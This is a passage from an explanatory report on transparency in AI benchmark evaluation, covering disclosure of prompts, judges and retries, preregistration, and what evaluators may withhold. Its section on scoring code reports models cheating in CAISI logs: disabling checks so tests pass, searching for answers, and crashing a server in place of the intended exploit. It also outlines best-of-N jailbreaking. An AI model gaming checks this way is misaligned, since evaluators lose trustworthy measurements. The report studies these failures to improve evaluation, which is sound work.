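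Other reviews have found gaps in published code and in descriptions of human grading. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) cites an earlier study in which 17 of 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues), a manual review of 284 papers, reports that descriptions of how people graded long texts often leave out important details. These omissions also affect automated tests, because evaluators check their judges against human grades.

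### Reading the Artificial Analysis methodology as an outsider

Artificial Analysis publishes one of the more detailed protocols. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine tests, and the methodology lists each test's weight, number of attempts and scoring method.

| Item | What the methodology states |
|---|---|
| Prompts | For AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, the full instructions to the agent and to the judge of its rubric |
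| Temperature | 0 for models that do not reason and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another value |
| Token limit | Usually 16,384 for models that do not reason, and the developer's maximum for those that do |
| Repeats | One, three or five attempts at each item, depending on the test |
| Judges | For most judged tests, the model's name and reasoning effort |
| Failed calls | Up to 30 attempts, then a review by staff |
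| Cheating | On the coding test FrontierCode, an attempt scores zero if a scanner finds that the agent looked up the solution |

Four of the nine tests use only one attempt at each item, and together they make up 45% of the index. Nobody can estimate from the official run how much a model's scores would change if Artificial Analysis ran those tests again.

Judge panels also differ in how they divide the grading. AA-Briefcase uses three judges from three companies for its rubric, but only one judge decides each check, so the other two can't outvote a mistaken one. Artificial Analysis always assigns the same check to the same judge, so every model faces the same judge on that check. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the index, all three judges grade every criterion. Readers couldn't tell which method was used from a report that mentioned only "a panel of three judges".

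An outsider who has a model's nine results can recompute the index. The only difficult step is AA-Briefcase, which produces an Elo rating, a number based mainly on wins and losses against other models. The methodology converts it with this formula, limiting the result to between 0 and 1:

Score = (Elo − 500) / 2,000

A rating of 1,500 becomes a score of 0.5. The test has a weight of 15%, so this score adds 7.5 points to a 100-point index.

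To check the nine results themselves, an outsider would need the raw outputs and the judges' verdicts, or would have to rerun the evaluations. The methodology links to public datasets for GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together account for 40% of the index. AutomationBench-AA and the CritPt subset use private tasks.

For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis also lists how its set-up differs from that of Surge AI, which created the test. It sends the documents to the model in a different form and uses a different judge, so it warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly.

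The rules for missing answers are less clear. On AutomationBench-AA, a task that ends in an error scores zero, but the company's general rule is to withhold results affected by persistent failures. If all 30 attempts at one AutomationBench-AA task fail, a reader can't tell whether the model gets a zero or the company withholds its result.

Of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, 272 include an image. Models that cannot accept images receive only the text of those questions, but their score still covers all 1,000. That score is reasonable for a customer choosing a general-purpose model. A reader comparing scientific knowledge also needs the scores on the 728 text-only questions, because a text-only model could lose up to 27 points on questions whose images it did not receive.

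Artificial Analysis says that blocked questions have no material effect on scores, but the statement does not give the number of blocked questions, define "material" or mention substitute models.

An effect that is small for a whole index can be large for a single test, as Vals AI's scores for Fable 5 showed. Artificial Analysis gave the share of substituted tasks for Fable 5 in a separate article. The number of questions each model missed belongs next to its score, because a general methodology can't include counts for each model.

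### Fixing the protocol before seeing the results

An evaluator could disclose everything these standards ask for and still have chosen the parser, the subset of items or the judge after seeing which gave the most favourable score. *Preregistration* means writing down the protocol and depositing a dated copy before seeing the results. Most countries require it for clinical trials of medicines.

PREP-Eval adapts preregistration to AI evaluation. The evaluator sets the goals, designs the evaluation and plans the work, then registers the plan before running anything. The published report can include the plan, so that readers can compare what the evaluator intended with what happened.

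Carro and colleagues want to prevent selective reporting and p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result). Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator compares them on ten unrelated benchmarks. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the evaluator publishes only a benchmark that shows a difference, readers will wrongly conclude that one model is better. A registered plan that lists all ten benchmarks would show readers that nine are missing.

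This kind of selection is hard to detect in developers' reports. According to Carro and colleagues, the largest AI companies disclose very little in recent reports about why they chose their benchmarks, or whether they also tested the model on others and left those out. The reason they usually give is that a benchmark is popular.

Preregistration does not make a bad test valid, and it does not stop an evaluator from secretly running the test before registering the plan. The definition used by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science usefully adds that evaluators approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model they will test. An independent body should still hold the dated copy.

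The main drawback of a plan is the time it takes, because the evaluator has to settle every choice before seeing any results and then explain each change. Carro and colleagues reply that a plan exposes problems before the evaluator has paid for the data. This is convincing for agent tests, which can cost thousands of dollars per model. It is less convincing for a test of 200 short questions that takes a few minutes to rerun, although such a test also needs only a short plan.

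Evaluators can't anticipate everything when they register a plan. For example, an evaluator who registered a biology test in May 2026 would not have expected Fable 5's filters to block most of the questions in June. Carro and colleagues describe the plan in PREP-Eval as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", and evaluators can revise earlier stages as long as they document and justify the changes.

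The network suggests recording what changed, why, and how the change affected the results. It would also help to record when the change happened and what the evaluator had already seen. An entry for the arithmetic test might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Original plan | The parser takes the last number in the reply |
| Change | The parser ignores numbers in parentheses |
| Reason | It read 35 instead of 155 in the train problem |
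| Results already seen | All 200 scores for both models |
| Scores under the original plan | Model A 75%, model B 76% |
| Scores after the change | Model A 78%, model B 76% |

The new parser is clearly better, but the evaluator switched to it after scoring the models, and the switch reversed the ranking. Readers who have both sets of scores can decide how much weight to give model A's lead. They might ask the evaluator to read model B's wrong answers as carefully as model A's.

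Few evaluators seem to do any of this. In Reuel and colleagues' data, the field for a link to a preregistration was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some evaluators may have registered plans that the software didn't find, but readers would have trouble finding them too.

### Are long checklists worth the effort?

STREAM's summary checklist has 23 questions for a test with a model as judge and a human baseline. Eval Factsheets has 27, and Reuel and colleagues measure benchmark documentation against 28 fields. A team that followed several standards would repeat much of the same information. Reuel and colleagues argue that such forms are tiring to complete and note that evaluators have not widely adopted them. The median benchmark in their data had 10.7% of the 28 fields filled in.

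A completed form may also be worth little. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's checking program checks that each entry is the right type, but it would accept a temperature of 999. Carro and colleagues warn that a factsheet written after the evaluation can make questionable practices look respectable.

McCaslin and colleagues argue the opposite, that a common template could save time. Companies often test models under severe time pressure, with several teams contributing to the same report, and a template would spare them from working out again what to include. It would also help readers notice gaps. For example, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a biology test, from multiple-choice to open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic. That may well have improved the test, but readers can interpret the score only if the report describes the change.

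Reporting would take much less work if software recorded most of the details. In their audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and concluded that better logging would help more than stricter peer review. They wrote additions to two agent programs, each about 30 lines long, that save a record at the end of every run. Once the software is in place, each further record takes almost no extra work.

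Automatic logging also reduces careless entries, because the harness copies the temperature it used and nobody has to remember it. It can't show why the evaluator chose the test or changed the plan, and any error in the logging code will recur throughout the record. If a harness logs refusals as successful calls, as Caura.ai's did, the counts will be wrong even though the record is complete.

The Canadian post recommends more disclosure for systems with greater risks, and warns that rigid requirements could encourage gaming. That is sensible, but evaluators with limited resources also need to know which items to put first, and the network's guide leaves that open.

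### A short minimum list

One way to choose which details to report is to keep only those that experiments have shown can change a result substantially. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduced four benchmarks and found that prompt design changed accuracy by five to nine points, and that the same kind of prompt change could help on one type of task and hurt on another. Most of the other effects in the table come from experiments described in earlier sections.

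| What to publish | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, exactly as sent | Changing one character between worked examples moved accuracy on MMLU by up to 29 points |
| Model snapshot, provider, date and generation settings | A higher token limit raised Qwen3-8B from 52% to 93% on GSM8K |
| Tools and agent software, with versions | Without tools, o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% on MatSciBench, according to *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* |
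| Number of attempts and how they were combined | The same agent runs gave 15.5%, 34.4% or 52.9% |
| The order of options or replies shown for each item | Reversing two replies changed 37% of one judge's verdicts |
| Scoring code, including the parse-failure rule | Pixtral scored 44.4% or 65.6% on identical outputs |
| The judge's snapshot and instructions, and its agreement with people | Five judges' rankings had a tau with the human ranking of between 0.17 and 0.89 |
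| Missing answers by cause, and any substitute model's share, for each model | Fable 5 scored 55.56% or 93.18% on GPQA Diamond |
| Every raw output and verdict | Correcting 27 reference answers and rescoring cut the gap between two models from 14 cases to 4 |

These effects are unusually large, but a reader can't tell whether a particular score was affected as much unless the evaluator publishes the details.

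A harness can record seven of the nine entries automatically. For the other two, people have to grade a sample of replies to find out how often the judge is right, and read enough of the missing answers to confirm that the software has sorted them correctly.

Preregistration is not on the list because the evidence that it reduces false findings comes mainly from medicine and psychology, and it would not help a reader interpret an existing score. For a new evaluation, a dated copy of the first seven entries, plus a rule for missing answers, would make a reasonable plan, since the evaluator has to make those choices before the first run anyway.

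## What may be withheld, and how to allow checking without full publication

Evaluators have most reason to withhold the last item on the minimum list, every raw output and verdict. The Canadian post from the AAIMES Network starts from maximum transparency but allows material to be withheld on three grounds: dangerous content, the findings of adversarial tests, and the risk that developers will train on the questions. Some evaluators also want to protect a commercial test set, or fear that models will exploit published scoring code. Each of these reasons justifies withholding only part of a protocol.

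| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the evaluator can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions enter training data | Items, reference answers, and outputs that reveal them | Prompt template, settings, repeats, scoring code, judge, refusal rule, counts of missing answers |
| Hazardous content | Dangerous items and outputs, and prompts that defeat safeguards | Number of attempts, judge's name, refusal rule, how experts wrote and checked the items |
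| Exploitable scoring code | Answer keys and hidden software tests | Parser, parse-failure rule, judge |
| Commercial value | Items still in use | Everything about how the test was run, and old items once new ones replace them |

### Training data, hazards and commercial value

The training-data argument for secrecy is that public questions end up in training data, which raises a model's score without making it more able. There is good evidence that models memorise public answers. Endor Labs confirmed cheating on 38 of 200 tasks when it tested Fable 5 on writing secure code, and almost all of it came from fixes the model had memorised. But secrecy works only if the answers are not available elsewhere. The original software projects had already published these fixes, so hiding the benchmark would not have helped.

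Developers may also be able to train for a test without seeing its questions. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, became public. The model scored 30.2%, against a previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replies that the weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Settling this would require results from other unfamiliar games. Either way, if an evaluator hid the format too, readers couldn't tell what the test measures.

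None of this is a reason to hide the judge's name, the number of repeats or the refusal rule, because a model can't learn the answers from them.

Hazard is a stronger reason to withhold questions, since a question about how to make a weapon may be dangerous even if nobody trains on it. The AAIMES Network suggests publishing how the evaluator created and validated such a dataset, perhaps with invented examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) does something similar for puzzles that are secret for other reasons. Between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two people solved each task that remained after selection. Readers therefore know, without seeing the hidden tasks, that people can solve them.

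In adversarial tests, the prompt itself may be dangerous to publish. The AAIMES Network would withhold from the public any feature of the metrics, protocol or test set that could help an attacker. An evaluator could easily apply this rule too broadly, for example by withholding the number of attempts. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Publishing the number of attempts helps an attacker very little, and readers need it to interpret either percentage.

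The commercial argument for withholding questions is that good ones are expensive to write and lose their value once rivals can copy them or developers can train on them. This is a fair reason to keep questions private while they are in use, but a weak one after they have been replaced, and an evaluator could release each retired set with its outputs. Disclosing methods is more important for a company that sells services to the developers it tests than for a disinterested evaluator. Copyright can also be an obstacle. Epoch AI has withheld its logs for the mathematics test MATH Level 5 because of discussions about copyright.

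### Does publishing the scoring code help models cheat?

Every automatic scorer probably has gaps. Publishing the code could make them easier to find, and models or their developers might then use them to raise scores.

Hamin and Edelman (2025) looked for cheating in past evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. They distinguish *solution contamination*, where a model obtains information that reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, where it exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task. The percentages they report are lower limits.

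| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of logs where cheating succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | 4.8% |

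These cases show that models exploit gaps, but they don't show that open code is the cause. A model doesn't need the evaluator's scoring program to search the web, disable a check in the files it is editing or flood a server with requests. The highest rate was on a benchmark that CAISI labels internal. Hamin and Edelman's main suggestions, which don't include hiding the scoring code, are to read the transcripts, close the loopholes, state the rules in the prompt and agree on which tools an agent may use.

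A more serious concern is that a developer could train a model to suit a published parser, as Lyu's results on answer format suggest. But Lyu detected the gains from answer format by rescoring the replies with other parsers, which an outsider can't do if the outputs and scoring code are secret.

Open code has also exposed large scoring faults, such as rules for handling parse failures that added up to 22 points to scores on MMAD and up to 30 on ScienceQA. By comparison, cheating added about five points on the worst-affected benchmark in CAISI's logs, assuming that every attempt that succeeded by cheating would otherwise have failed. The comparison is rough because these scoring faults are among the largest known, the cheating figures are minimum estimates, and newer models may be better at finding loopholes.

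When a benchmark's harness is open, a developer can compare it with its own, as OpenAI did in a dispute over ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares the official harness with OpenAI's, which kept the model's reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations. On one public game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official one.

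OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but anyone could examine the same code. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, told The Decoder that he accepted general settings available to all customers but not software built for the benchmark. He was willing to let settings differ between companies, even though this might make the comparison less equal, provided that ARC Prize reported the settings and cost.

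ARC Prize now describes two kinds of harness, a standard one and one that uses the provider's own features, and labels their results separately. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, while ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95% for the GPT-6 family, presumably with the harness that uses the provider's features.

Publishing the parser, the parse-failure rule and the judge therefore seems worth the risk, while answer keys and hidden software tests can stay private. An evaluator who is still worried could release the scoring code with the results, since models that had already taken the test could not have used it.

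### What partial measures let an outsider check

| Measure | What an outsider can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A few public items with outputs | Whether the prompt and scorer work on those items | That the hidden items are similar |
| A held-out set | Whether a model does suspiciously better on the public items | The scores on the hidden items |
| Logs closed to web crawlers | The outputs and verdicts | That the logs are complete |
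| Full details for a trusted body | The body's statement about the result | The body's competence and independence |
| A hash published in advance | That a file released later is the original | That the evaluator did not prepare several versions |
| A certificate for a published run | That the result has not changed since publication | That it was right in the first place |
| A third party's test on unseen data | That somebody other than the developer ran the test | The third party's procedure |

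Epoch AI uses public test items and restricts automated access to its logs. For most of the tests it runs itself, a log viewer shows every exchange with the model and how the scorer marked each answer. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, stops web crawlers from collecting the questions for training data. A person can still read everything and could copy it elsewhere.

For FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, the viewer covers only ten public questions. Ten typical logs would have a 65% chance of containing at least one mistake if the scorer misjudged 10% of answers, but only an 18% chance if it misjudged 2%. Checking ten logs can therefore reveal a serious scoring fault but will often miss a smaller one.

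Suppose an evaluator divides 400 questions at random, publishes 200 and holds out the rest. A model scores 85% on the public half and 75% on the held-out half. The standard error of the gap is about four points, so the ten-point difference is fairly good evidence that the model had seen the public questions or close copies. With only 20 held-out questions, the standard error would be about ten points and the same gap would be weak evidence.

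The AAIMES Network says that how much to withhold is an open question. It adds that withholding a small fraction of the questions gives little protection, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar questions for training.

ARC Prize compares scores on the public and private tasks in its own tests. It publishes the code, along with the outputs, costs and individual scores for public tasks, but keeps other tasks private. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the model passed 115 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (95.8%) at the highest reasoning effort, compared with 90.4% of the hidden ones. For solutions that the public submits to this test, ARC Prize requires the two scores to be within three percentage points of each other. Opus 5's gap is 5.4 points, but if the two sets are about the same size, the standard error of the gap is about 3.3 points, so the gap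 could be due to chance.

ARC Prize also watches for a narrowing gap between scores on the public and hidden tasks, which could mean that the hidden tasks have leaked. This warning stops working when scores are very high, because a model that scores 98.5% on the hidden tasks can score at most 1.5 points higher on the public ones, whether or not anything has leaked.

The AAIMES Network would give the public enough to understand a result, governments and oversight bodies more sensitive material under controls, and developers the details they need to fix a weakness. For reports on chemical and biological risks, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company give the omitted details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in its report. The statement should make clear whether the third party recomputed the scores from raw outputs or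 only read a description of the test.

A **hash** is a digital fingerprint calculated from a file, and several of the studies described earlier published them. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its hash. An evaluator can publish the hash of its hidden questions and protocol before the test and later show the files to an auditor, who recalculates the hash to check that they have not changed. The same method can show that a result did not change before its release.

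A hash may not keep a short file secret. Ten questions with four options each have only 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. A dishonest evaluator could register ten protocols and reveal only the one that gave the best result, so whoever holds the dated hashes should publish the full list.

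**Certificates.** Alseelawi and Aljumaily give every run published on Mizan, their Iraqi Arabic benchmark, a hash-based certificate. A public page shows whether a certificate is valid or revoked, and later runs do not overwrite earlier ones. The two runs they withdrew because of technical failures both had certificates, so an outsider could have confirmed that nobody had altered the scores, even though they were wrong. A chart of the results exposed the problem. The certificates protect the published results but don't keep the questions out of training data, and Mizan's private set is still empty.

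A third party can test models on data their developers have not seen. NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme in July 2026 to do this. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it begins with models that handle images and text in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Participation is voluntary. Researchers can contribute datasets and receive comparisons of leading models, and developers can submit models and receive detailed results.

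This should make selective reporting harder if NIST publishes every result. It also gives all the models the same questions and scoring. But outsiders have to rely on NIST for the quality of questions they can't see, so, like any other evaluator, the programme needs to disclose its prompts, settings and treatment of missing answers. NIST cautions that the first version has few datasets and that its results may not predict performance in other uses.

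### Why ARC Prize did not test Claude Fable 5 at launch

Even when an evaluator withholds questions from the public, testing a closed model means sending them to servers that its developer or a cloud company controls. ARC Prize therefore requires every provider it tests to agree to zero data retention, so that the provider does not keep the prompts or outputs. It calls the tasks it sends out "semi-private" because it accepts that some may still leak over time. It shares a separate private set, for its competition, with only a few trusted parties.

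Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026 came with a rule that conflicted with this policy. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers the model, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. It does this to detect misuse that becomes visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in controlled cases, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

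*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on these terms, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

The decision was reasonable because a stored copy of the tasks could leak, which would undermine every later score on them. Retaining the tasks is different from training on them, and Anthropic's controls would have made a leak less likely, but some risk would have remained. A promise of zero retention would not remove all doubt either, because ARC Prize cannot inspect a provider's servers to check it. The decision did leave readers without a verified ARC score when Fable 5 came out. A score on the public tasks, labelled as such, would have partly filled the gap, but *ARC Prize 2025* explains that ARC Prize reports top scores only on its hidden sets.

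Test sets about biology or cybersecurity could be at greater risk under the same rule. Safety systems are more likely to flag those questions than abstract puzzles, and flagged material can stay on the servers longer and reach a human reviewer.

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic offered its next major model, Claude Opus 5, with no data retention. ARC Prize published verified scores for it in July. ARC Prize now also lists Fable 5, with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 but no score on ARC-AGI-3. The table gives Fable 5's release date but not when or on what terms it was tested, so it doesn't show how ARC Prize resolved the conflict. Anthropic may have made an exception, or ARC Prize may have changed its mind about the risk.

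Those retention terms matter for later results too. If the hidden tasks spent 30 days on Anthropic's servers, a reader might be more cautious about the 93.8% that Fable 5.2 later scored on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize could clarify this without revealing any tasks by adding the test date and retention terms to the table.
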